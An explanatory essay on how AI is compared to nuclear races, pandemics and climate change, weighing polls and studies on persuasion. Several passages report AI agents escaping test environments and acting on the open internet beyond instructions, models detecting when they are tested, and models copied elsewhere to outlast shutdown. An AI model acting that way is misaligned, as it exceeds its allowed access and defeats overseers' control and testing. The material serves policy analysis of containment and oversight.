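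He thinks a treaty at the start would be too easy to break. When the superpowers reduced their nuclear weapons in the 1980s, each kept thousands, so neither would have gained much by secretly building a few more. A country that secretly broke an agreement on superintelligence might gain a permanent lead within months. He would wait until the United States was clearly going to win, then offer China and others a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in their affairs if they accepted limits. He also fears that a dictator with superintelligence could stay in power forever, since robot police would never refuse an order. Someone who shares that fear could reasonably accept some risk of an accident to prevent such a dictatorship.

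This is a much better argument than "we beat the Germans", but it still depends on the leader spending its lead on safety, which is hard to count on. People in Washington more often use the race argument to support leaving companies alone. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) observed that the commission's proposal came when neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much regulation of AI. An official who has spent years warning that any delay helps China will also find it hard to announce a six-month pause.

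The plan also requires China to stay calm while the United States pulls further ahead. Aschenbrenner doesn't really expect that, since he writes that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous". *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his essays are "performative", meaning they help to create the dangerous world they claim to describe. The Soviet case gives this some support, because Stalin had only a small bomb programme until Hiroshima and made it a top priority two weeks later.

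### Deterrence between AI powers

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang drew a different lesson from nuclear weapons in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They objected that a Manhattan Project for AI would be too large to hide and that rivals would respond rather than let it give one country dominance.

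In place of a Manhattan Project for AI, "Superintelligence Strategy" describes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each country watches the other's AI projects. If one seems close to a superintelligence that would let it dominate, the other sabotages the project, first with cyberattacks on the training run and, if those fail, perhaps with strikes on data centres. Because both countries know this, neither tries to build such a system. The proposal doesn't need a treaty or much trust, and the temptation to sabotage a rival's project will exist whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. The paper also recommends keeping the United States competitive and keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and rogue states.

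The Cold War comparison is weaker than the name suggests. Mutual assured destruction deterred countries from using weapons they already had, and nobody could mistake a nuclear attack for something else. Under the AI version, a government would have to judge how close its rival was to finishing its AI system. American officials misjudged the progress of German physicists and later of the Soviet missile programme, and a similar mistake could lead a country to bomb a data centre that was training a harmless chatbot. An attack might also come too late, since the developer could already have copied the model to another site.

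Deterrence can also support the opposite rule. According to Hatz, Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. That threat would discourage the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on. Someone who says that deterrence kept the peace in the Cold War therefore has to explain which act it should deter in the case of AI.

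### Race and war in political speech

Daniel Stone, a researcher at Cambridge, has studied who uses these metaphors. In an August 2024 talk, *International AI Narratives Research*, he described a sample of 300,000 words on AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States. Much of it came from committee hearings, and he used social media comments on the hearings to represent the public. He sorted the language into what he calls narrative frames, 49 of which he derived from a database of 685 metaphors and 82 earlier studies (Stone, 2026, *Narrative Frames*).

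Stone found that technology companies mostly talked about a race, while civil servants talked about a journey. Advocates and academics used many metaphors but often chose war. He thinks the advocates are making a mistake, because a war needs an enemy and they don't agree on one. In his view, most of the public distrusts technology companies but doesn't think they are evil, so people look for a more believable enemy and settle on China. They then want an American champion, which the companies were already offering.

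Stone's talk doesn't show that the effect he warns about occurs. It gives no counts for the frames and reports no test of what audiences concluded. People may name China because politicians keep doing so. In the 2018 arms race experiment, a warning that the race could end in war slightly reduced support for military AI, which is, if anything, the reverse of what Stone predicts. He also promises "double-digit improvements" from well-chosen metaphors, which is more than most published experiments have found.

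Stone's division of statements into war language and race language is also open to question. One of his examples of war language is a statement that AI could endanger humanity's existence, which many people would consider a literal claim. His main example of race language comes from Amodei, who told a Senate committee that companies were racing to be first and that testing should therefore happen at "regular checkpoints". Stone argues that rules in a race only make the winner look legitimate and leave unquestioned whether to race at all. That may be true of some speakers, but Amodei was using the metaphor to ask for oversight, so advocates shouldn't assume that a speaker who says "race" opposes rules.

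### Polls on safety and a lead over China

Two American polls from 2026 suggest that voters support safety rules more than the race argument implies. Only one, a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April, asked directly about losing a lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if this might give China the lead. More Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, though by a smaller margin than among Democrats.

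Change Research, which polls mainly for Democrats and progressive groups, does not give the percentage or the exact question in the text of its summary. The wording matters because "potentially" losing a lead sounds much milder than certainly losing one, and people may have pictured a lead in chatbots instead of weapons. Swartz describes a March 2025 poll of 2,299 voters as showing a similar result, but it asked about American companies becoming less competitive globally, which is a smaller loss. Most people in that poll also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China down. So voters seem to want both safety and the lead, as they did in the 2018 experiment, and to choose safety when a pollster makes them pick.

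The second poll comes from the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, which surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). They chose mandatory standards over no regulation by 78% to 8%. But the wording strongly favoured standards, which the poll described as stopping AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control, while the alternative put all responsibility for illegal use on users. On a fairer question, the same voters still preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65% to 22%.

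In the institute's report, 72% of Republicans backed export controls on AI to adversaries, and the same share backed compulsory safety tests before release. This shows that support for safety rules is compatible with wanting to hold China back. However, none of the report's choices sets safety against a lead over China, so the results don't directly test the argument for racing.

Neither poll measured how the words "race" or "Manhattan Project" affect opinion. A conjoint experiment would be a good way to study the trade-off between reducing risk and falling behind China. Researchers would show people pairs of policies that differ at random in details such as the chance of losing control of AI, the size of China's lead and whether that lead is commercial or military. The results would show how large a Chinese military lead voters would accept for a given reduction in risk, which a single question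 about "falling behind" can't measure.

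## Comparing AI to pandemics and engineered pathogens to argue for early action

People who compare AI to a pandemic want action before the danger is obvious. They make the comparison in different ways that audiences can easily confuse. Some say that AI progress is like an outbreak that grows while most people ignore it. Others say that an AI system is like a dangerous virus that could escape from a laboratory. Still others warn that a person could use AI to make a real virus, which is a causal claim rather than an analogy.

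| Use | What would support it | Early action it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress as an outbreak | Measurements of abilities or effects that keep doubling | Preparing before the effects are visible |
| An AI system as an escaped pathogen | Tests in which systems get out of closed environments | Containment rules, licences for risky experiments |
| AI as a tool for making pathogens | Trials of whether AI helps people with laboratory work | Limits on what models will explain, screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

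The laboratory comparison is the most useful of these for policy, because biologists already have rules for containing dangerous organisms. The outbreak comparison shows why waiting can be harmful but offers little guidance on what to do. Both can also bring to mind Covid, which people remember in very different ways.

The warning that AI could help someone cause a pandemic needs different evidence from the analogy between AI and pandemics. Researchers can give AI to one group of novices and only the internet to another, then compare how far each gets with laboratory work. A large advantage for the AI group would be alarming even if AI progress had stopped, but it would not be evidence that AI systems could escape human control. The remedies also differ. Screening DNA orders could stop an attacker from making a pathogen with or without AI, but it would not stop an AI agent from attacking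 a power grid. The 2023 statement that listed AI beside pandemics did not claim that AI would cause one, although a listener could easily think it did.

### "February 2020" and its critics

In an essay posted on X on 10 February 2026, Matt Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, asked readers to remember February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and anyone stockpiling toilet paper looked odd. About three weeks later, everything had changed. In *Something big is happening in AI*, a shortened version that Fortune published, Shumer (2026) wrote that AI was at the same stage of "something much, much bigger than Covid".

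Kahn (2026), in *Matt Shumer’s viral blog about AI’s looming impact on knowledge workers*, reported that the essay had more than 55 million views in 24 hours. QOSHE's *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn’t Trying to Scare You* (2026), a copy of a New York magazine interview, gives 73 million by Thursday morning and warns that X's figures are not always reliable. A view also doesn't mean someone read all 5,000 words.

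According to PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data*, Julian Schrittwieser of Anthropic made the comparison before Shumer, in September 2025. He likened talk of an AI bubble to the early reactions to Covid, when in his view the scale of the coming pandemic was already "obvious from extrapolating the exponential trends".

Shumer's warning is about jobs. He says that he can describe an app to an AI system, leave for four hours and come back to a finished product, and that lawyers, accountants and doctors will soon have the same experience. He tells readers to pay for the best models, practise with them for an hour a day, save money and be careful about new debt. He doesn't ask for any law. The pandemic comparison makes this advice feel urgent, but the advice doesn't come from it, since he tells readers to use AI every day and people prepared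 for Covid by trying to avoid the virus.

Several critics object to the speed that the comparison implies. A virus spreads without anyone's permission, whereas a bank has to approve an AI system and connect it to its records. Kahn also points out that software is unusually easy to automate because a computer can check whether code runs and passes its tests. Law and medicine have no equivalent check. Kahn describes a test of AI on professional tasks in which human experts agreed about the quality of the results only 71% of the time. The technology writer M.G. Siegler calls the pandemic "not a great analogy" because it changed the world within weeks, although he expects AI to change more in the long run.

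In *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Shumer's essay "weaponized hype". Shumer had cited a trend, measured by the research group METR, in the length of tasks that AI can complete, but he didn't mention that the standard was succeeding only half the time. Marcus is right that a business can seldom rely on a system that fails that often. But a stricter standard would mainly shorten the tasks that AI is counted as able to do today. It would not show that their length is growing more slowly, and the comparison with an outbreak depends on the growth rate.

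John Coogan writes in *AI Is Not Covid* that everyone in tech knew in February 2020 how fast a virus could spread because, unlike most people, they were used to exponential curves. But by 2026 hundreds of millions of people had used a chatbot, so an audience is now more likely to have misjudged AI than to have never noticed it.

### Exponential growth bias

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each period. People tend to expect it to add the same amount instead, an error that psychologists call exponential growth bias. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every four months, it reaches 2^(*t*/4) after *t* months, while a straight line through its values at zero and four months gives 1 + *t*/4. After eight months the two figures are 4 and 3, a difference that is easy to overlook, but after two years they are 64 and 7.

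*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) tested whether explaining exponential growth would change opinions. It reports three online studies with Americans in the second half of March 2020, when infections were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants guessed the number of cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the overall growth by 45.7%.

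The researchers then tried two corrections. In one study, half of the participants read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. In the other, everyone learned the doubling time and forecast the number of cases 15 days ahead, but half had to write down four intermediate estimates first. Their final estimates were 173% higher than those of the other half. Both corrections also increased support for social distancing, and the effects were statistically significant, though not overwhelmingly so (*P* = 0.019 and 0.024).

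That November, a smaller German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* (Jäckle and Ettensperger, 2021), repeated the step-by-step exercise with 124 students and found that it raised estimates by 142%. Students who did the exercise were also more supportive of limits on social contact, but showed no clear difference on masks, restaurant closures or part-time school attendance. Testing four measures meant there was up to a 19% chance that at least one would pass the usual significance threshold by luck. Jäckle and Ettensperger also re-examined the American data and suspect that 10 to 15% of participants hadn't read the questions properly, which would have pushed the estimates up. There is good evidence that step-by-step arithmetic corrects the bias, but only fairly weak evidence that it changes policy views.

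A forecast can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right. The German students read that the United States had 25,000 cases on 22 March and 50,000 three days later, and they had to estimate the figure for 9 April. Doubling every three days gives 1.6 million, while a straight line gives 175,000. Growth slowed, partly because people stayed at home, and the confirmed count that day was about 460,000, which is closer to the straight-line estimate. Someone who uses the pandemic to explain AI progress therefore has to explain why the doubling should continue. Growth in AI could slow if developers run short of money, chips or electricity, or speed up if AI systems take over more of the research, and the history of Covid doesn't show which is more likely.

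Growth in what AI can do is also different from growth in the harm it does. Deaths roughly double a few weeks after infections double, but there is no reason to expect twice as many victims when the longest software task that AI can complete goes from four hours to eight. Most of the extra ability may go into useful work, including fixing security flaws. Harm could also rise more suddenly than measured capabilities if a system that has always failed at the last step of an attack learns to complete it. A speaker who shows a rising curve should say what it measures and explain separately how that leads to harm.

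### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

In 2026 some security researchers began calling an AI agent's escape from a test environment an "AI lab leak", according to IBTimes UK's *AI 'Lab Leaks' Could Be Harder to Contain Than COVID*. The phrase spread after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In *What went wrong*, written for CNN, Gold (2026) contrasted the strict regulations for experiments on dangerous viruses with the absence of such rules for escaping AI agents.

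American guidelines set four biosafety levels for laboratories, with stricter rules for more dangerous organisms. At level 1, students can handle harmless bacteria on an open bench. Level 3 is for organisms such as the tuberculosis bacterium, which can cause serious disease when inhaled, and it requires controlled airflow and restricted entry. At level 4, researchers work with viruses such as Ebola in sealed cabinets or in suits with their own air supply. Gold's contrast makes biology look a little better regulated than it is, at least in the United States. The guidelines are not law by themselves. Federal law covers a list of especially dangerous organisms and toxins, and many other requirements apply only to laboratories that take government money.

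Anthropic loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels on this system when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Level 1 covered systems with no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program, and level 2 covered the chatbots of the time. A system reached level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed early signs of autonomy. Higher levels required better protection against theft of the model and stricter limits on its use. The policy took from biology the idea that containment should increase with the hazard and be ready before the work begins.

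AI developers can't apply safety levels as easily as biologists can. A biologist usually knows what a microbe does to people before choosing a laboratory for it, but an AI developer has to train a model to find out what it can do. Anthropic's answer in 2023 was to repeat its tests during training each time effective computing power had grown fourfold. Anthropic also sells access to its level 3 models, whereas a level 3 laboratory keeps its microbes inside. It first applied that level in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or other weapons. Anthropic was using a system borrowed from biology laboratories to address the literal danger of AI-assisted pathogens, which may be one reason audiences confuse the analogy with the danger.

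The word "leak" is also misleading about what happens after an escape. A virus copies itself in each person it infects. An AI agent that reaches the internet can do damage without copying itself, and its developer can stop it by switching off the computers it runs on, unless the model has already been copied elsewhere. The first step after an AI escape should therefore be to shut down the agent's computers and cut its network access, a step that has no equivalent in a pandemic.

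### Gain-of-function research and licences for experiments

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and most of it is harmless. The controversial kind makes a dangerous pathogen more contagious or deadly. Its defenders say it shows which natural strains to watch and helps with vaccines. Critics reply that scientists could learn much of the same from safer experiments, and that one accident could start a pandemic.

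The US government's biosecurity advisers first saw the ferret work when it was ready for publication. By then the viruses existed, and the advisers could only debate how much detail the journals should print. They recommended leaving some out, then changed their minds. The lesson for AI is that regulators should require a licence before the experiment, because a regulator who first hears of a dangerous model at its release has missed the riskiest period of testing.

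Some AI tests closely resemble this research. Gold notes that companies often remove a model's safeguards during testing to see everything it can do. IBTimes UK reports that in 10 of 122 cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, agents went beyond their instructions and acted on the open internet. Banning such tests would leave developers ignorant of what their models can do, so it makes more sense to set conditions on them. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told CNN that engineers might have to travel to a data centre and plug in directly instead of working through the cloud, and that companies should be able to cut a model's network access by hand. A regulator could make both measures conditions of a licence.

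Deciding which experiments need permission has also been hard in biology. In 2014 the United States stopped funding certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS, and scientists complained that the pause also covered routine research. Case-by-case review replaced the pause in 2017 but examined only a few projects over the next several years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function work. The government enforced these policies mostly through its funding. AI companies raise their money from investors, so requiring a licence for AI experiments would take a law.

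Even experts disagreed about the size of the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working on contagious, deadly influenza had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. Fouchier's estimate was millions of times lower. Some researchers want to borrow risk thresholds from nuclear licensing and apply them to AI, which would probably cause the same dispute. Required precautions, such as a disconnected network, are easier to inspect than an estimated probability.

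### What people remember about Covid

Some people remember the pandemic mainly as a time of exaggerated warnings. A commentator at The Cannon Online describes Shumer's essay as a replay of the "Covid panic", with the same insider's tone and instructions for staying safe. The commentator quotes advice to the British government in 2020 to increase "the perceived level of personal threat" among complacent people, and concludes that readers should be suspicious of anyone who writes this way. The article also claims that Covid was much less serious than predicted. This is a poor description of a disease that the World Health Organization estimates was associated with about 15 million excess deaths in two years, but people who believe it will take a comparison between AI and Covid as a reason to worry less about AI.

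In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) make the more careful objection that starting with a pandemic was bound to frighten people, and that the panicked measures of 2020 weren't well suited even to a virus. They want legislators to protect access to AI and subsidise training in it, the reverse of what most people who warn about AI want. Shumer later said he had not meant to scare anyone.

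These are the views of a few writers, and no poll shows how common such reactions to the comparison are. There is better evidence that Americans have lost trust in medicine generally. In surveys by Roy Perlis and colleagues, the share of adults with a lot of trust in doctors and hospitals fell from 71.5% in April 2020 to 40.1% in January 2024. Advocates who say the authorities should have acted sooner on Covid will therefore meet many listeners who think the authorities did too much. Lammers and colleagues also found that conservatives underestimated the virus's growth more than liberals did, so some of the people with the most to learn about exponential growth may be among the least willing to learn it from Covid. Advocates could explain it just as well with a savings account or bacteria in a dish.

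A pandemic can also compete with other dangers for attention. In *Credible Threat*, Bostrom, Böhm and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 3,203 Americans in April 2020 to answer questions about either the coronavirus or climate change. People saw both as serious threats, but they thought they could do more personally about the virus and felt a greater moral duty to do so. Then 800 of them chose which of six kinds of research the government should fund, three for each threat. The climate group supported an average of 1.00 kinds of climate research and 1.45 kinds of pandemic research, while the coronavirus group supported 0.61 and 1.72.

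Bostrom and colleagues see some support here for a "worry budget", in which concern about one threat leaves less for another. But people who supported one kind of policy also tended to support the other (a correlation of 0.41), which suggests that worry about one threat can accompany worry about the other. Every participant answered questions about one threat or the other, so the survey can't show whether the virus questions lowered support for climate research or the climate questions raised it. The survey also didn't cover AI, but it gives speakers who compare AI to pandemics a reason to check that listeners leave thinking about AI policy rather than vaccines.

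The greater sense of personal control could also mislead people. Anyone could slow the virus a little by staying at home, but a family can do almost nothing about how a company tests its models. AI also has benefits, unlike the coronavirus. Chilson and Frazier cite a hospital that uses it to find its most urgent patient messages. A listener who thinks of AI as a disease may try to eliminate it or wait for it to pass, and neither is a sensible policy for a technology that hospitals want to keep.

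Another difference is that an AI agent can study the software that confines it for weak points. A virus can evolve around a vaccine, but it can't plan a way through the laboratory's air filters. Biosafety rules are still a good model for preparing containment in advance, and an advocate can explain them without mentioning Covid, since American laboratories were using the four biosafety levels decades before it. Rules for AI agents, though, would also have to require people to try to break the containment before an agent does.

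## Comparing AI to climate change to argue from scientific warning

Governments had a few weeks' warning of Covid, but climate scientists have been warning them for decades. People who compare AI to climate change want listeners to act on expert warnings about a danger that is still mostly ahead. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, wrote in its July 2026 *Preliminary Report* that governments that wait for clear evidence of a danger may lose the chance to prevent it. At the report's launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know," according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

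The comparison also explains why a warning may not be enough. A country that burns coal keeps all the cheap power and shares the warming with everyone else, so it gains by continuing even if all countries would be better off stopping together. Likewise, an AI company that delays a model for more testing loses customers to its rivals, while the added safety benefits everybody. If both descriptions are right, asking individual countries or companies to hold back won't achieve much, and governments need an agreement that covers all the main competitors.

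Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) draw a more modest lesson from climate diplomacy in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*. They argue that a shared scientific account of the problem was a precondition for progress on climate change, though not a guarantee of cooperation, and that countries need one for AI too.

### The climate panel and the AI Safety Report

The usual model for such an account is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Two UN bodies set it up in 1988, and it does no research of its own (IPCC, 2024). Hundreds of scientists volunteer to assess the published literature, using defined terms for how certain they are. "Likely", for example, means a probability of at least 66%.

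Governments have an unusual amount of control over the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. According to a second IPCC fact sheet (2024), member governments go through each summary line by line until they agree, while the scientists check that any change fits the full report. Governments accept the full chapters without line-by-line editing.

The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report. Countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park asked for it, and the British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that its writers had "full discretion" over the content. The table compares the two.

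| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Assess climate science, impacts and possible responses | Assess general-purpose AI; the 2026 edition covers only risks from the most capable systems |
| Authors | Hundreds of volunteer scientists in three working groups | A chair and a writing team of more than 30, with over 100 experts contributing |
| Sources | Mainly peer-reviewed research | Published research, some of it not peer-reviewed |
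| Government approval | Line by line for the summary | None; government nominees comment on drafts |
| Time between reports | Five to seven years | About one year |
| Policy recommendations | None | None |

The AI report can be produced faster because governments don't have to approve it. An IPCC-style assessment of AI that began in 2020 would have reached governments around 2026, and its authors would have planned it before ChatGPT existed. Not needing approval also keeps governments from bargaining over the text. Pouget and colleagues mention accusations that the IPCC has made overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. Ireland's representative, who found the tone of the first AI report "excessively negative", could record a dissent but could not make the authors change it.

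The disadvantage is that governments can more easily ignore a text they never approved. The United States is not among the 29 countries that nominated advisers for the 2026 report, although China is. Approval doesn't guarantee commitment either. American officials spent decades negotiating IPCC summaries, but in January 2026 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the panel.

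Pouget and colleagues recommended both kinds of report for AI, a fast one by independent scientists and a slower one that governments would help write through the UN. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a compromise in which an advisory council could change the UN report's wording by a two-thirds vote. The UN adopted neither proposal. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke explains why: developing countries wanted some link between governments and the panel, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The UN panel therefore writes its own annual reports, and Bengio is one of its two chairs.

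AI now has two independent scientific assessments but no body in which governments must agree on the findings. Someone who calls for "an IPCC for AI" should therefore say whether they want more science or more government involvement.

### Party division

Climate change did not always divide American politicians by party. AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026) reports that the Republican president George H.W. Bush championed the UN climate treaty in 1992 and that the Senate ratified it unanimously. The Trump administration is now leaving both the treaty and the IPCC, and Trump has called climate change a hoax. Surveys have shown a wide gap between Republican and Democratic voters on the issue for many years.

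The evidence that climate change divides the parties is strong, but the claim that comparing AI to it would spread that division to AI is conjecture. No one seems to have published an experiment that tests this by telling members of both parties that AI is like climate change and then measuring their support for AI rules. The worry is still reasonable, because most Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll supported compulsory safety tests, and the comparison could reduce that support if it made the tests sound like a Democratic cause.

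Avoiding the word "climate" might not remove the problem. When Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the withdrawals, he described the international bodies as "captured by the interests of actors advancing their own agendas". He was objecting to a kind of institution, so the objection would apply equally to a global panel on AI. Advocates who want conservative support might do better to start with domestic safety tests.

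AI could also become a partisan issue even if no one compares it to climate change. Climate change became one partly because oil companies spent years casting doubt on the science. The comparison should carry less political risk in countries where the main parties broadly agree on climate policy.

### Distance, fatigue and rivalry

Climate forecasts often describe the year 2100, so listeners may infer that AI will also do its harm slowly and far in the future. This is conjecture too. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, many people already thought AI was "not a threat yet", but the statement they were responding to didn't mention climate change. Listeners may also be less likely to make this inference than they were a generation ago, since people now associate climate change with this year's floods and wildfires. A speaker can counter it by giving dates, such as when a company expects to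 automate its own research.

Warning fatigue, if it exists, is harder to counter. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that in 2025, 37 years after the IPCC began its work, the world emitted about 58.4 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, almost the same as the year before. This is evidence that warnings did not produce enough action, but not that audiences have grown tired of them, since a government can believe the scientists and still put cheap fuel first. The 2021 film *Don't Look Up* used a story about a comet to express frustration at ignored climate warnings, but nobody has shown that people who share that frustration care less about AI as a result. A more specific risk is that listeners will conclude that international agreements don't work.

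Some climate campaigners may also resent the comparison as an attempt to take attention and money from their cause. People who rejected the 2023 statement on AI extinction often named climate change as a more important problem, which is some evidence of rivalry. But they did so without hearing the comparison, and people can think another problem matters more without resenting those who work on AI.

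The best related evidence is mildly reassuring. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three survey experiments with about 10,800 people, some of whom read headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi did not test concern about climate change, so campaigners who fear that AI warnings reduce it could still be right.

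### Confusion with AI's own energy use

AI also contributes to climate change, because data centres use a great deal of electricity. A listener who hears "AI is like climate change" may therefore think the speaker means AI's electricity use. Official reports differ on whether to cover AI's environmental effects alongside its other risks. Bengio and colleagues dropped environmental impacts from the 2026 edition of their report, while the UN panel covers security and environmental implications under one heading.

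Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages about these environmental effects on 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could reduce energy use in buildings, others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does in a year, and a control group read nothing. Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100, and the table shows how much each message changed the average answer relative to the control group.

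| Question | Favourable message | Unfavourable message |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI's effect on the environment be positive? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Will AI's effect on humanity be positive? | +1.8 (not significant) | −10.5 |
| Should AI companies face stricter environmental regulation? | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |

The messages changed what people believed about the environment much more than they changed support for regulation. The favourable message did raise support for government subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, perhaps because it was about saving energy in buildings. According to the paper's abstract, the favourable message lowered support for regulation, but that result missed the usual significance threshold (*p* = 0.069). The unfavourable message raised support for regulation, and that result was significant (*p* = 0.027), but only on a one-sided test. A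 two-sided test would have given about 0.054. Brodeur and colleagues registered their expected direction in advance, so the one-sided test is legitimate, but the evidence is not strong.

Citing a scientific study rather than a news article in the message made almost no difference. This suggests that advocates may be wrong to expect the words "scientists warn" to persuade people by themselves, although the two versions differed by only a few words.

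None of the messages compared AI to climate change, so the experiment can't show whether the comparison works or how often it confuses people. It does show that information about AI's electricity use can make people gloomier about AI's effect on humanity. But the regulation people were asked about was environmental, and a data centre that runs entirely on solar power can still train a misaligned system. More efficient training would reduce emissions but could also make dangerous systems cheaper to build, so the two concerns sometimes call for opposite policies. A speaker who uses the comparison should say at once that it is about how governments respond to expert warnings, not about electricity.

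### Measured warming and disputed forecasts

Climate scientists can explain and measure how the harm happens. John Tyndall showed in 1859 that carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and an observatory in Hawaii has recorded the amount in the air since 1958. The world has warmed by about 1.4°C since pre-industrial times. Scientists can also estimate what further emissions will do. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) report described in the Mail & Guardian, five more years of carbon dioxide emissions at current levels would total about 200 billion tonnes and add around 0.1°C.

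UNEP can estimate that one path of emissions cuts has a 66% chance of keeping peak warming to about 1.7–1.8°C. Nobody has a similar formula for AI, and Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. AI researchers also have worse data, because companies keep much of the latest information secret, whereas anyone with the right instrument can measure carbon dioxide. Some AI models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes test results less reliable.

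AI experts disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe, so a speaker who says that scientists agree about AI the way they agree about climate change is wrong. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, depending on how the question was worded. The advisers to the AI Safety Report include both Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a "normal technology".

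But the consensus among climate scientists is that people are causing the warming. They agree much less about the chance that it will end civilisation, which is closer to what Grace and colleagues asked about AI. Governments also acted before the climate evidence was complete. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC said scientists were unlikely to detect the human effect on temperature unequivocally for a decade or more. Countries agreed on the climate treaty two years later. This history supports acting on AI under uncertainty, though those governments knew how the harm would come about.

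### Gradual warming and capability thresholds

If damage rises in proportion to emissions, halving future emissions prevents about half of the future damage, and late action is still worthwhile. The danger from AI may not rise in proportion to capability. If a system can escape its developer's control only above a certain level of capability, slowing progress by half would postpone the danger without reducing it, unless people used the extra time to develop safeguards.

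Climate plans can also allow for exceeding a temperature limit and later returning to it. UNEP's most ambitious path exceeds 1.5°C of warming and has about an even chance of returning to that level by 2100, partly by removing some 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. A developer that lost control of a superintelligence might have no way to regain control.

The contrast is not absolute, because warming can push ice sheets and ocean currents past points of no return, and some harms from AI build up slowly. For example, the UN panel warns of a "gradual erosion of information integrity", according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. Climate change is a better comparison for that erosion than for loss of control. No one knows where a dangerous capability threshold is, or whether there is only one. That uncertainty favours rules based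 on test results rather than annual targets like those for emissions.

Thresholds also affect how much damage a country can do by refusing to join an agreement. AP's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground in fight* (2026) reports that UNEP's forecast of warming under current pledges rose by about 0.1°C in a year because of the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and revised figures for past emissions. A country that stayed outside an AI agreement could do far more damage if it built an uncontrollable system.

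On the other hand, an AI agreement would need fewer members at first than a climate agreement. The Standard reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. By comparison, the whole G20 produces three-quarters of greenhouse gas emissions. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer may be a better precedent, since a few companies made most of those chemicals and governments phased them out fairly quickly.

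### What climate policy built

Climate policy has partly worked, although critics can point to nearly four decades of meetings and record emissions. dpa-AFX's *Global Warming Will Breach 1.5°C, Requiring Deep, Fast Cuts, UN Reports* (2026) notes that since the 2015 Paris Agreement, renewable energy has boomed, coal and oil have grown more slowly than forecasters expected, and climate policies have cut emissions in many places. UNEP now expects about 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, down from projections of 3 to 3.5°C around the time of the agreement. Cheaper solar panels account for some of the improvement, though government subsidies helped make them cheap.

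Countries agreed on the climate treaty four years after founding the IPCC, but took another 23 years to adopt the Paris Agreement. The treaty was easier to accept because it did not require the United States to cut its emissions. It set a general goal, arranged regular negotiations and committed countries to inventory their greenhouse gases. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement were both negotiated under it.

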